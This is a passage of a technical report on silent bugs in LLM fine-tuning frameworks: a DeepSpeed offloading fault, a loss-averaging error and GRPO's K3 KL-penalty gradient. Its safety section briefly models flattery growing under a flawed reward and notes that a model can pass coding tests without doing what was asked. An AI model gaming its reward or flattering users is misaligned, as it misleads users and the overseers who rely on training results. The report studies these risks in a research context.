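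A hosted service concentrates use more than a popular package does. TRL users may have dozens of different versions installed, some from before a fault appeared and some from after it was fixed. Customers of a hosted service generally use whatever version the provider is running that day. A fault in the provider's gradient code could affect all of them at once, but a fix could also reach them all at once, without anyone reinstalling anything. Customers would find it harder to detect the fault themselves if they could not inspect the provider's code.

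Alternatives are appearing, such as VeRL-Tinker, which verl's maintainers released in August 2026. It lets people run a training loop written for Tinker with verl on GPUs they control. A customer who doubts a result could use it to repeat the experiment on different underlying software.

### Data that would settle the question

Hugging Face already collects some of the missing information. According to its *Usage Stats Collection* page, TRL sends an anonymous message each time a user's program sets up a trainer. The message records the TRL version, the type of trainer, the kind of model, the training engine and roughly how many GPUs the run uses. Published totals would measure use much better than download counts do, because they would exclude reinstalls and runs on automated test systems. They would also show how long people keep using old versions.

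Even so, the totals would be incomplete. Users can switch the messages off, and computers without internet access cannot send them. TRL records customised trainers only as "other", which may hide some of the projects that build on it. The messages leave out settings such as β, so they could not show how many people rely on a default. They also omit the DeepSpeed version, which an investigator would need to count the runs exposed to a DeepSpeed fault.

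Counting runs would still give a student's experiment the same weight as a chatbot with a hundred million users. To estimate how many people a fault could affect, researchers would need to know which software trained each widely used model. Developers could list the framework, both engines and their exact versions in each model's report, and note any public code they had copied or modified. A company with a private framework could list the public packages it relies on, with their versions, without releasing its own code.

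## Two bugs that weakened supervised fine-tuning across frameworks

Records of that kind would have been useful in April 2026, when Limozin and colleagues reported two silent bugs in software that many researchers use for supervised fine-tuning: the DeepSpeed bug and the averaging error inherited from pretraining software. Together they made supervised fine-tuning perform worse than it should have, and several papers proposing alternatives used the weakened version as their baseline.

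### The DeepSpeed fault

Adam, the optimiser in most fine-tuning runs, keeps two running averages for every weight in the model, which can take more memory than the weights themselves. DeepSpeed has two ways to reduce the memory each GPU needs. The first, ZeRO, splits the optimiser's data across GPUs at stage 1, the gradients as well at stage 2, and the weights as well at stage 3. The second, offloading, moves the optimiser's data from the GPUs to the computer's main (CPU) memory. This slows each training step but lets a team train a larger model on the same GPUs.

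With offloading, the software has to carry gradients from the GPU to CPU memory. Suppose it splits a batch into four micro-batches. Correct code works like this:

1. It computes the gradient of the first micro-batch and stores it in CPU memory.
2. It computes the second gradient, adds the stored one to it, and stores the sum.
3. It does the same with the third.
4. It adds the stored sum to the fourth gradient and passes the total to the optimiser.

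The faulty code stored a gradient only after the first micro-batch. It added the second gradient correctly on the GPU but never saved the result, so the third micro-batch started again from the first gradient alone.

Limozin and colleagues write in the body of their paper that only the first micro-batch's gradient reached the optimiser, but in the abstract they write that the "intermediate" ones were lost. DeepSpeed's corrected source code fits the abstract better, because on the last micro-batch it adds the new gradient to the stored one and passes the result straight on. If the abstract is right, a faulty run with four micro-batches would have used only the gradients from the first and fourth, and a run with two would have lost nothing.

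On either account, a run with many micro-batches lost the gradients from most of its data. If four GPUs share a batch of 64 examples and each works through its 16 examples one at a time, the optimiser would get the gradients of four or eight examples instead of 64. The gradient would also be too small, but Adam largely compensates for that by scaling each update relative to the recent size of the gradients, so the missing examples probably caused most of the harm.

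A September 2024 repair introduced the fault. DeepSpeed's *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload* corrected a counter that numbered the micro-batches 1, 2, 3, 4 in the first update and 0, 1, 2, 3 in every later one. The same change rewrote the conditions for copying gradients and put the copy to CPU memory in a branch that ran only for micro-batch 0. The fault survived for about a year and a half, until Limozin moved one function call out of the branch in DeepSpeed's *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*. Limozin acknowledged there that someone had pointed out the problem in a comment on the 2024 change. The fault persisted even though someone had noticed it, and the case for sharing code rests partly on the idea that with enough users somebody will notice a mistake.

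A run was exposed only if it combined ZeRO stage 1 or 2, an optimiser offloaded from the GPU, and gradient accumulation. OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options* lists the first two among its DeepSpeed settings, as `zero_stage` and `adam_offload`. TRL and Llama-Factory users can choose the same combination when they configure DeepSpeed.

The sample fine-tuning command on OpenRLHF's project page uses stage 2 without offloading, so anyone who ran it unchanged would have been safe. Users who ran out of GPU memory and switched on offloading, the obvious remedy, would have been exposed. Teams with little hardware were therefore probably at greater risk than well-equipped ones.

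### The averaging fault

In supervised fine-tuning, the loss is normally the average over all response tokens in the batch. The faulty code averaged the loss within each micro-batch, then averaged those averages.

Suppose one micro-batch has 10 response tokens with a mean loss of 2.0, and another has 1,000 tokens with a mean loss of 1.0. The true average per token is (10 × 2.0 + 1,000 × 1.0) ÷ 1,010, or about 1.01, but averaging the two means gives 1.5. The gradient is computed from this loss, so the mistake affects learning as well as the logged figure. Every token should have a weight of 1/1,010. Instead, each token in the short micro-batch gets 1/20 and each token in the long one gets 1/2,000, which is 100 times less.

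The same fault occurs across GPUs if each GPU averages the loss over its own tokens before the software combines the results, so a run can have it without using gradient accumulation. Response lengths nearly always differ, so Limozin and colleagues conclude that the fault affects almost every step of supervised fine-tuning. It is therefore far more common than the DeepSpeed fault, which needed a particular combination of settings.

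A developer might have a good reason to give short responses more weight per token, such as making every response count equally. *Loss functions in NeMo RL*, part of the manual for NVIDIA's framework, distinguishes losses that work token by token from those that work response by response. The faulty code weighted tokens unintentionally, according to how much other text was in the same micro-batch, which depended partly on GPU memory. Two teams with the same data and batch size could therefore weight that data differently because one had GPUs with more memory.

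Gradient accumulation should give the same loss as processing the whole batch at once, but it gave a higher one. Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024) credits a researcher named Zhaofeng with first noticing the discrepancy in 2021 and Benjamin Marie with rediscovering it in October 2024. A popular explanation was rounding error, although researchers had found that more precise arithmetic made no difference.

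Daniel and Michael Han, who run Unsloth, kept the batch at 16 examples and split it in different ways, from all 16 at once to one at a time. The more micro-batches they used, the higher the loss. When they removed the division by the number of tokens, all the loss curves coincided, so the division was at fault. They also compared the trained weights. Rounding alone moved the weights 0.0068 from the full-batch result, while the faulty runs ended up 0.0196 to 0.0286 away, so the error had changed the models too.

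The Hans offer a proof that the faulty loss is always too high, but it assumes that every response has the same total loss, regardless of length. If the 10 tokens in the earlier example had a mean loss of 1.0 and the 1,000 tokens a mean loss of 2.0, the faulty method would again give 1.5, but the true figure would be about 1.99. The logged loss can therefore be too high or too low, so users cannot detect the fault just by looking for a high value.

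Unsloth released a correction on 15 October 2024 and reported two days later that it had worked with Hugging Face to correct Hugging Face's trainers as well. According to Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, the standard trainer now divides the loss by the total number of predicted tokens across all micro-batches, but anyone who writes a custom loss function has to include that division themselves. One user at the time, jiosephlee, asked in *Clarification on Recent Changes to Loss and Gradient Accumulation* whether custom losses were supposed to handle it and wrote that the issue itself was "not entirely clear to me".

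verl's developers corrected their version in November 2025, 13 months after Unsloth's post. Before then, a researcher who checked OpenRLHF against verl could have found the two in agreement about the averaging, since both did it wrongly.

### What each fault cost

To separate the effects of the two bugs, Limozin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, on about 46,000 problems with worked solutions by DeepSeek's R1 model. They used four versions of OpenRLHF, one with both bugs, two with only one bug fixed, and one with both fixed. They also ran the same task in verl, which by then had the correct averaging and has never used DeepSpeed. For each setup, they trained three models with different random seeds and averaged their scores on five mathematics tests and MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge.

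| Software | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both faults | 48.3 | 0.8 |
| OpenRLHF, averaging corrected | 49.1 | 0.9 |
| OpenRLHF, DeepSpeed corrected | 53.4 | 0.4 |
| OpenRLHF, both corrected | 54.0 | 0.2 |
| verl | 53.8 | 0.1 |

Correcting DeepSpeed alone raised the score by 5.1 points, far more than the variation between seeds. Correcting the averaging fault added 0.8 points with the DeepSpeed fault present and 0.6 with it gone. With three runs per configuration, differences that small could be chance. The averaging fault certainly gave tokens the wrong weights, but this experiment is weak evidence that it made the model worse at mathematics. It might matter more for data that mixes one-line answers with long ones, which this experiment did not include.

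The faulty models would not have looked suspicious. They still solved 85.9 per cent of the problems in MATH-500, a widely used test, compared with 89.7 per cent after both corrections. The gap was much wider on the harder AIME 2024 competition problems, at 25.8 per cent against 34.9, but a researcher who saw only the lower score would probably have attributed it to the difficulty of the problems.

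Both bugs left signs in the training logs. The DeepSpeed fault shifted the average loss and made the gradient norm, a measure of the gradient's overall size, much too small. The averaging fault left the loss at about the right level but made it fluctuate more. A user would have needed a correct run for comparison to recognise either pattern.

A second framework was useful for this but not strictly necessary. When the researchers kept OpenRLHF and moved the optimiser back onto the GPU, the gradient norm returned to the level they saw in verl. The Hans likewise found the averaging fault by changing the number of micro-batches within one program. In both cases, changing a setting that should not affect the result was enough to reveal the fault.

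### How the faults distorted published comparisons

The usual recipe for training a reasoning model is supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Since 2025, several teams have proposed "mixed-policy" methods, which combine the two in a single stage, and have reported that these beat the usual recipe. LUFFY, by Yan and colleagues, is one of the best known. They ran LUFFY in verl but trained the fine-tuned baseline in OpenRLHF, using DeepSpeed at stage 2 with an offloaded optimiser. The DeepSpeed bug therefore weakened the baseline but did not affect LUFFY.

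That was worse than a fault affecting both sides. If it had taken five points off every model, the ranking might have survived. Here the use of two frameworks, which looks like the sort of diversity that protects against shared faults, turned an error in one of them into an apparent scientific result. Diversity helps when researchers run the same method in both frameworks, as Limozin and colleagues did. (The averaging fault was less one-sided, since the researchers had to correct it in LUFFY and ReLIFT too when they reran them.)

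The weak baseline then spread in different ways. ReLIFT trained its own in Llama-Factory, which can have the same DeepSpeed fault. Prefix-RFT took its baseline figures from LUFFY, so the error got into that paper without anyone running the faulty code again. HPT says only that it tried to follow earlier work closely.

SRFT's baseline was weak for a different reason. It used a larger batch and a learning rate (which controls the size of each update) ten times lower than the others. Using correctly working software, Limozin and colleagues got a score of 48.3 with those settings and 53.8 with LUFFY's. The poor settings thus lowered the score by 5.5 points, almost as much as the two bugs together. A weak baseline is therefore not enough to show that the framework is broken.

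The next table compares the corrected recipe with the five mixed-policy methods. Limozin and colleagues reran LUFFY and ReLIFT once each. For the other three methods, the table gives the scores their developers published. "Other subjects" covers science and general knowledge.

| Method | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, other subjects | Llama, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only, corrected | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
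| Fine-tuning then reinforcement learning, corrected | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| LUFFY | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |

In mathematics, the ordinary recipe outscored every rival, by 3.8 points on Qwen and 22.2 on Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model. A shortened version, with 50 steps of reinforcement learning instead of 500, scored 55.6 on Qwen. That was above all the mixed methods, and it used a little over half of LUFFY's computation.

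The Qwen margin deserves some caution because differences between two laboratories' set-ups can be as large as the margin itself. LUFFY reported 50.1 in mathematics, 3.8 points more than Limozin and colleagues obtained when they reran it. Outside mathematics, SRFT still leads the corrected recipe by 2.6 points.

The Llama margin is too large to dismiss in this way, but it does not measure the damage from the faults. Limozin and colleagues did not train Llama with the faulty software, so the 22.2 points are the advantage of one training method over another. They think the gap arises because Llama's pretraining included little mathematics. Under a mixed method, reinforcement learning then has nothing to reward until the model happens to produce correct answers, whereas a fine-tuned model already produces them.

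Earlier teams had reported that Llama could not follow the full set of instructions they gave Qwen, so they gave it a simpler version. After correct fine-tuning, Llama followed the full version without difficulty. Limozin and colleagues suspect that the earlier fine-tuning had been too weak. If so, researchers had mistaken a fault in their software for a limitation of the model.

It is uncertain how far these findings extend. The experiments cover two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, trained only on mathematics. ReLIFT's exact settings and most of HPT's are unpublished, so Limozin and colleagues had to assume that those two baselines had the same problem. They also did not test a mixed method applied after correct fine-tuning, which might work better than either approach alone.

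The bugs have been shown to harm research papers, but nobody has shown that either one weakened a model in public use. For the large models in the previous section, developers named frameworks other than TRL, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory. Smaller companies do fine-tune models with all three, though, and some of them have surely offloaded the optimiser to save memory. The bugs also lowered general performance, which is easier to notice and less worrying than a change in how often a model refuses dangerous requests, for example. None of these experiments measured refusals or honesty.

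### The state of the repairs

DeepSpeed's maintainers accepted Limozin's correction, which first shipped in version 0.19.0. The release notes list it as a fix to the "gradient norm", so a user could easily mistake the bug for a logging error.

The same release repaired two more silent faults in gradient accumulation, one of them again in the offloading code. DeepSpeed's *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step* describes runs that kept only the last of several gradients when the user's own program, instead of DeepSpeed's setting, controlled the accumulation. It also adds automatic tests, including one that fails if Limozin's correction is undone.

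DeepSpeed's *Fix BF16_Optimizer last-microbatch grad leak under ZeRO-1* describes the other fault, which left the last micro-batch out of the average across GPUs. With two GPUs and four micro-batches, this misplaced an eighth of the gradient. A contributor trained a small model twice with the same total batch, split differently, and the final losses differed by 0.103, compared with 0.0002 without DeepSpeed. Three such faults in one release suggest that this part of the code is easy to get wrong and that Limozin's discovery was not an isolated case.

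The status of the averaging bug is less clear. OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory still had it in April 2026, when Limozin and colleagues submitted a correction to OpenRLHF. No fix appears in OpenRLHF's news list, which runs to September 2026, but the list mostly covers new features and might omit one. Until the maintainers confirm a fix, OpenRLHF users can check by training on the same batch with different numbers of micro-batches and comparing the losses.

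## How one way of computing the KL penalty spread

The DeepSpeed and averaging bugs were clear mistakes, because the code did something its developers had not intended. The KL penalty in GRPO is harder to classify, because many frameworks calculated it as the GRPO paper describes, but that method does not give the gradient that the paper's objective requires. The method spread mainly as a published formula, which developers implemented in separately written code.

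### Three estimates of the same quantity

Frameworks usually estimate the KL divergence with one of three formulas, which come from *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020), a blog post by one of the inventors of PPO. For a sampled response y, they are:

K1 = log π(y) − log π_ref(y)

K2 = ½ · (log π(y) − log π_ref(y))²

K3 = π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1 + log π(y) − log π_ref(y)

K1 comes straight from the definition of KL divergence. It is unbiased, meaning its average is exactly right, but it is noisy. It is negative whenever the reference policy gives a response more probability than the policy does, although the KL divergence can never be negative. K2 is never negative and is usually less noisy, but its average is slightly wrong. K3 adds a term to K1 that averages zero and cancels much of the noise. It is unbiased and never negative.

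Schulman tried the formulas on pairs of bell curves. When the curves were close together, with a true divergence of 0.005, K1's standard deviation was 20 times the true value and K3's was 1.4 times. When they were further apart, with a true divergence of 0.5, K2 was 25 per cent too high on average, while K3 was still unbiased and a little less noisy than K1. Schulman concluded that K3 "appears to be a strictly better estimator."

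That conclusion was about measuring the divergence, which Schulman noted is often just a diagnostic in reinforcement learning. The post does not cover the gradient used to reduce the divergence during training.

### Why a good estimate can give a wrong gradient

A small change in the weights affects the average of K in two ways. It changes the value of K for each response, and it changes how often the policy produces each response. By the product rule of calculus, the full gradient is therefore a sum of two terms:

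∇KL = E[ K(y) · ∇log π(y) ] + E[ ∇K(y) ]

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and E is an average, as before. The first term comes from the change in sampling, and the second from the change in K.

Frameworks compute gradients by automatic differentiation, a feature of PyTorch that traces how the loss depends on the weights. It starts from responses that have already been sampled, so it cannot trace how the weights affected which responses were sampled. Adding K to the loss therefore produces only the second term. Subtracting K from the reward produces only the first, because the software treats the reward as a fixed number and adjusts the probability of the response that earned it.

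Whether half of the gradient is enough depends on the formula. These results hold when the rollouts come from the current policy:

- **K1 in the loss** has no effect on average. The reference policy is fixed, so ∇K1 is just ∇log π(y). Its average is the sum of ∇π(y) over all responses, which is zero because probabilities always add up to 1.
- **K1 in the reward** gives the intended gradient, since the missing second term is the one that averages zero.
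- **K2 in the loss** also gives the intended gradient. Differentiating the square produces K1 · ∇log π(y), which is the first term for K1. K2 is a biased estimate of the divergence with an unbiased gradient.
- **K3 in the loss** gives the gradient of a different quantity, KL(π_ref ‖ π), in which the two policies have swapped places.

KL divergence is not symmetric, so the swap matters. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is large when the policy produces text that the reference policy would almost never produce, while KL(π_ref ‖ π) is large when the policy has stopped producing text that the reference policy would. Researchers use the name "reverse KL" for both. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) uses it for KL(π_ref ‖ π), and *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) uses it for KL(π ‖ π_ref). It is clearer to call KL(π ‖ π_ref) the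 intended divergence and KL(π_ref ‖ π) the swapped one.

The size of the error depends on how far the model has drifted from the reference policy. For each sampled response, the intended gradient multiplies ∇log π(y) by log(π/π_ref), while K3 in the loss multiplies it by 1 − π_ref/π. The two multipliers are almost equal when the policies nearly agree. If the policy is 1,000 times more likely than the reference policy to give some response, they are 6.9 and 0.999. K3's multiplier can never exceed 1, so the correction it applies to a response levels off even as the model drifts further from the reference policy on that response.

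### A model with two possible answers

Suppose a medical assistant can answer a question only by naming a dose or by cautiously advising the user to see a doctor. A single logit θ sets the probability p of the cautious answer through p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). If the reference policy gives the cautious answer with probability q, the intended gradient is p(1 − p) · (logit p − logit q), where logit p means log(p/(1 − p)). Putting K3 in the loss instead gives a gradient of p − q.

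Training has lowered the probability of the cautious answer from 0.99 to 0.5 in one case and raised it from 0.5 to 0.99 in the other. Training subtracts the gradient from θ, so a negative gradient makes the cautious answer more likely.

| Penalty | Policy 0.5, reference 0.99 | Policy 0.99, reference 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended gradient | −1.15 | 0.045 |
| K1 in the reward | −1.15 | 0.045 |
| K2 in the loss | −1.15 | 0.045 |
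| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| K3 in the loss | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| K3 in the reward | −0.66 | −0.44 |

K3 in the loss restores lost caution with less than half of the intended force, and it reverses added caution with almost 11 times the intended force. K3 in the reward is worse, because when the assistant has become more cautious, the penalty has the wrong sign and moves the policy from 0.99 towards 1, further from the reference policy. This happens because the assistant now rarely names a dose, and K3 is very large, about 45 here, for a rare response that is much more likely under the reference policy. Subtracting that value from the reward makes the response rarer still.

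The same β can therefore lead to very different models. Suppose the reference policy flatters the user in 1 per cent of its answers, and a flawed reward favours flattery by twice β. Training would settle at about 7 per cent flattery with the intended gradient, and about 51 per cent with K3 in the loss. If the reference policy already flattered users half of the time, K3 would limit flattery more than the intended gradient would, to 81 per cent rather than 88.

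A developer could not correct for this by rescaling β, because matching the intended result with K3 would require about twice the β in the first case and a little over half of it in the second.

### Single tokens and whole responses

The example treats a response as one choice, but a language model chooses hundreds of tokens, one at a time. The divergence for a whole response is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, so frameworks usually calculate K token by token and add up the results.

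Putting K in the loss causes a second error, because an early token affects which tokens the model chooses later. If the policy starts an answer in an unusual language, the first word may add little to the divergence, but every later word may then be unlikely under the reference policy. A token-level loss computes the penalty for each token separately, given the text before it, and omits the first word's effect on later divergence. Tang and Munos show that such a loss gives at best part of the gradient for the whole response, even if it uses K2. K1 in the reward can give the full gradient if each token's penalty includes the divergence of the tokens that follow.

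K3 in a token-level loss is further from any standard objective. At each token it follows the swapped divergence, but on text written by the policy. The swapped divergence for a whole response is defined on text written by the reference policy. Tang and Munos conclude that the result is not even part of the gradient of any existing sequence-level divergence.

A claim that a KL penalty is "unbiased" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the value or the gradient is unbiased, whether the claim applies to tokens or whole responses, and whether the rollouts come from the current policy.

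### From a blog post to the frameworks

Early work on training chat models from human preferences put K1 in the reward, according to Shah and colleagues. In 2024, Shao and colleagues' GRPO replaced K1 with K3 and moved the penalty from the reward to the loss. Both changes had sensible reasons. K3 is always positive and less noisy, and keeping the penalty out of the reward made the advantages simpler to calculate. Together, though, the changes replaced the intended divergence with the swapped one. Shao and colleagues correctly cited Schulman for the claim that K3 is unbiased, but that claim applied only to K3's value.

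DeepSeek used the same penalty for its R1 model, which made GRPO popular, and the frameworks then adopted the method. Hugging Face gives the K3 formula in TRL's manual and credits Schulman. In verl's *Config Explanation*, the setting that selects K3 has the comment "for grpo". verl calls K3 `low_var_kl`, short for low-variance KL, which makes it look like the safe choice. verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* links to Schulman's post, which recommends K3 and contains no warning about gradients.

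Copying probably also helped the method spread. The *Config Explanation* for siirl, another training framework, has the same KL settings as verl's, with the same values and comments. Tang and Munos also found the method in Open Instruct, the code behind the Tülu 3 models, and in the pseudocode of several later papers.

Comparing frameworks that used this formula would not have exposed the problem, and neither would reading the training logs. K3 measures the divergence accurately, so the logged figure would have shown the model's true drift while the penalty acted on something else.

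### What the experiments found

Tang and Munos, working at Meta, first tested the gradients on a toy problem with 100 possible outcomes. With K1 in the loss, the policy drifted away from its target, as expected if the gradient is pure noise. With K3, the policy moved closer to the target, but more slowly than with the correct gradient. When they added a reward, K3 led to a different final policy from the one the objective defines. Taking more samples did not remove the difference, so noise was not the cause.

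The difference nearly disappeared when Tang and Munos trained a real model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, on 7,500 mathematics problems with β at 0.001. Using K3 in the loss earned about the same reward for a given amount of drift as using the correct token-level gradient. They suggest that the model stayed so close to its starting point that the two divergences were almost equal. Only K1 in the loss was clearly worse, with the most drift for the reward earned.

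The difference reappeared in distillation, where a small model learns to imitate a large one. The 8-billion-parameter model wrote the responses and was trained to reduce its divergence from a 70-billion-parameter model. The two models started far apart. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the divergence, and gradients for the whole response reduced it faster, but using K3 in the loss reduced it only a little. This result probably overstates the harm in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the KL divergence is a small addition to the reward rather than the entire objective, as it is in distillation.

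Shah and colleagues ran a broader comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same kind of mathematics problems, using K1 and K3 in both the loss and the reward, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The results varied more than the theory alone would suggest:

- K3 in the reward made training collapse, partly or completely, at every β.
- K1 in the loss made Llama unstable at every β except 0.1, and Qwen at some values. (The text and a figure caption disagree about Qwen at 0.1.) In theory it should have behaved like training with no penalty, so Shah and colleagues blame the added noise.
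- K1 in the reward, the correct form, trained stably.
- K3 in the loss also trained stably, which surprised them.

Of the two stable forms, K1 in the reward did better than K3 in the loss. With K1 in the reward and a β of 0.05, Qwen scored 6 per cent higher on mathematics and 19 per cent higher on college physics, chemistry and biology, which Qwen had not trained on. These differences are relative, so a rise from 50 to 53 would count as 6 per cent. Llama gained more in mathematics (16 per cent) than in science (4 per cent).

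Shah and colleagues also tested the theory directly by putting the penalty in both the reward and the loss, which supplies both terms of the gradient. With Qwen and a β of 0.1, this worked for both K1 and K3, and each beat K3 in the loss alone. Using K3 in both places gave the best science scores of any version.

These results favour the correct gradient but leave some doubt about why it did better. Shah and colleagues compared the methods at equal β, but the two-answer example shows that the same β need not constrain the model equally under both. Lower values of β gave higher scores with both methods, so K3 in the loss may have scored lower partly because it constrained the model more. Shah and colleagues measured how far the models drifted and how varied their responses were, but found that neither directly explained the gap. A fairer test would compare the methods at equal drift, as Tang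 and Munos did. Comparing at equal drift might also explain why Tang and Munos saw so little difference, though their β was also at least 50 times smaller.

### Bug, approximation or design choice

Tang and Munos call the K3 loss a "bug". In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) treat the direction of the divergence and the estimator as design choices. They show that K3 is exactly an "unnormalised" KL divergence, a version that also works for quantities that do not add up to 1. They then work out how to weight each version so that its gradient matches the chosen objective.

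Putting K1 in the loss is a bug whatever the developer intended, because the penalty then has no effect on average. Putting K3 in the loss is an error relative to the objective that Shao and colleagues wrote down, but it is a good approximation while the model stays near its starting point. That may be why it caused too little trouble to be noticed. It becomes a design choice when a developer knows that it follows the swapped divergence, wants that, and sets β accordingly. A developer might want the swapped divergence because it discourages a model from abandoning any of the responses it used to give.

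Most users turned on an option labelled as a KL penalty without choosing how it was computed, and reasonably assumed that it penalised the divergence named in the manual.

As with GRPO's length bias, checking the code against the paper would not have revealed the error. To find it, someone had to derive the gradient from the objective or check it numerically on a problem small enough to solve exactly, such as the two-answer example.

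### The repairs

verl's developers added an option that keeps the accurate K3 value for the logs but takes the gradient from K2. Users select it by adding a plus sign to the estimator's name, as in `k3+`, according to nano-verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, a copy of verl's manual. But the option did not work. In April 2026 a contributor, MaxwellJryao (2026), reported that it had crashed on the first training step that used it ever since its introduction, because the code failed to remove the plus sign before looking up the name. The fix changed one line and added tests, including one that checks that `k3+` has the same gradient as K2.

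Anyone who tried the option would have noticed the crash at once, so the bug's persistence suggests that few people had tried it. The uncorrected K3, by contrast, ran without raising an error.

DeepSeek revised the method itself in December 2025. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the company multiplies K3 by a ratio, π/π_old, where π_old is the version of the policy that generated the rollout:

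corrected K3 = (π/π_old) · K3

For fresh rollouts, the two versions are identical and the ratio is 1, so the value of the penalty does not change. Its gradient does change, because π in the ratio still depends on the weights, so automatic differentiation now includes the sampling term it previously omitted. For fresh rollouts, the corrected gradient equals K2's. For older rollouts, the ratio also adjusts for tokens that the current policy would choose more or less often than the version that generated them.

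DeepSeek presents the change alongside other measures to stabilise training and gives a practical reason for it. When a sampled token has become much less likely under the policy than under the reference policy, the original K3 gives it a very large weight. In the two-answer example, where the common answer has a probability of 0.99 under the policy and 0.5 under the reference, the rare answer contributes a gradient of 48.5 each time it appears, and the common answer contributes 0.005. A group of eight rollouts has a 92 per cent chance of containing no rare answer, so the gradient from the penalty is close to zero in most groups and very large in a few. The correction reduces the rare answer's contribution to 3.9.

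The correction applies to each token separately, so DeepSeek's description of the gradient as unbiased is true of the token-level divergence. The gradient still omits the effect of early tokens on later ones. Shah and colleagues add that none of the four versions they studied gives the exact gradient for whole responses when rollouts come from an older policy.

TRL's developers first adopted DeepSeek's correction as an option. The manual listed it as off by default when version 1.6.0 was the stable release. By version 1.10.0, Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a guide to reproducing published methods in TRL, described it as on by default. Users who upgrade therefore get the better gradient without having to know about it.

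One drawback of the change is that someone who trained with a β of 0.001 before and after upgrading would have applied two different penalties under the same setting. For the more cautious assistant in the example, the force would drop from 0.49 to 0.045. Hugging Face's sample configuration for DeepSeek-R1 now has a similar problem. It uses DeepSeek's β of 0.001 but leaves the correction on, whereas DeepSeek trained R1 with the original K3.

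The same guide contains another error that its users could copy. It states that the GRPO paper does not give its settings and offers R1's instead, with a β of 0.001. Shao and colleagues did give their settings in that paper, including a β of 0.04, which is 40 times larger.

### From a flawed penalty to no penalty

By the time these repairs arrived, many developers had stopped using a KL penalty. TRL's default β of 0.0 removes it, and Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation* gives the same default. In verl the KL loss is off by default, but the manual tells GRPO users to turn it on, which gives them K3 with a coefficient of 0.001. A verl user who follows the manual therefore trains with a different objective from one who keeps the defaults, though both would say they used GRPO in verl.

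Other frameworks vary in how they handle the penalty. EasyDeL, a smaller training library, sets β to 0.04 in its configuration file, the value in the GRPO paper. For users who want the correct form, Shah and colleagues list the settings that put K1 in the reward. In OpenRLHF, users choose K1 as the estimator and leave the KL loss off. In SkyRL, a framework for training agents, they have to select K1 and also move the penalty to the reward. The developers of prime-rl, another open-source framework, appear to have removed the KL loss.

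Published recipes show the same trend. Among those in Hugging Face's guide, DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO set β to zero. R1 and INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on volunteers' computers, use 0.001.

Dropping the penalty saves memory and time, since the software no longer has to load a second copy of the model and run it over every rollout. It also gives the model more freedom to find new solutions. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud, 2025) proposes relaxing the penalty only on the tokens that matter most for exploration. DeepSeek found that a weak penalty or none can work better in some fields, such as mathematics. Shah and colleagues got their best results on a code-reasoning task with no penalty.

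The main theoretical reason is that the penalty may matter less when software can check an answer against the truth, as a viewer suggests in Lambert's *Q&A 3*, a lecture for his textbook. A model trained on human preferences can exploit the errors of the second model that scores it, but software can check a sum without such a model. Lambert broadly agrees, adding that in work on Tülu 3 the models learned mathematics this way without getting worse at other things. He also notes that the report on Kimi K3, a recent model from Moonshot AI, never mentions KL in its training objective, and calls this "quiet omission" the default among leading developers.

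Shah and colleagues, however, found that a KL penalty helped when they trained models asynchronously, on rollouts from policies several updates old. Training on a number puzzle became unstable without the penalty but stayed stable with either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, at a β of only 0.005. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, developers who train models to use tools are also limiting drift again, but usually from the policy that generated the rollouts instead of from a fixed reference policy. This steadies individual updates but does not stop a model from moving far from its starting point in many small steps.

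### Whether it matters for safety

The experiments by Tang and Munos and by Shah and colleagues tested models on mathematics, science, code and number puzzles. They can show that a wrong gradient reduces accuracy or stability, but not whether it makes a model less honest, less likely to refuse dangerous requests or more likely to exploit flaws in its reward.

Shah and colleagues cite earlier research in which the KL penalty reduced over-optimisation of a flawed reward, so there is reason to expect the choice of estimator to have some effect. In the flattery example, the wrong gradient let flattery, which the reward wrongly favoured, grow to seven times the intended level. That example has only two outcomes and uses figures chosen to make the difference visible. With a β of 0.001 and a reward that favours flattery by a full point, both versions of the penalty would be far too weak to prevent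 it. The choice of estimator therefore probably matters most when β is large enough to restrain the model, which it is not in many current recipes.

The default of no penalty probably affects more models than the estimator does. Hugging Face justifies this default with studies of reasoning tasks, where software can check the answers. But it also applies when a company uses TRL to train a customer-service assistant with a second model as the judge. Lambert's argument does not cover that case. Checkable rewards can also have gaps, since a program can pass all the tests for a coding task without doing what the user asked.

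A direct experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could train copies of one model on a reward with a known loophole, one with no penalty, one with K3 in the loss, and one with K1 in the reward. They would then record how often each copy used the loophole and how often it still refused dangerous requests. They would need to compare the copies at equal drift as well as at equal β, to separate the effect of the wrong gradient from the effect of a weaker penalty.

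## Faults in reward handling and their effect on behaviour

The KL penalty limits how far training moves a model from a reference model, while the reward determines which behaviour training reinforces. Experiments and a few incidents at AI companies suggest that a mistake in the code that computes, scales or passes on the reward can change behaviour more directly than a wrong KL gradient does, sometimes with little effect on test scores.

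### Longer wrong answers

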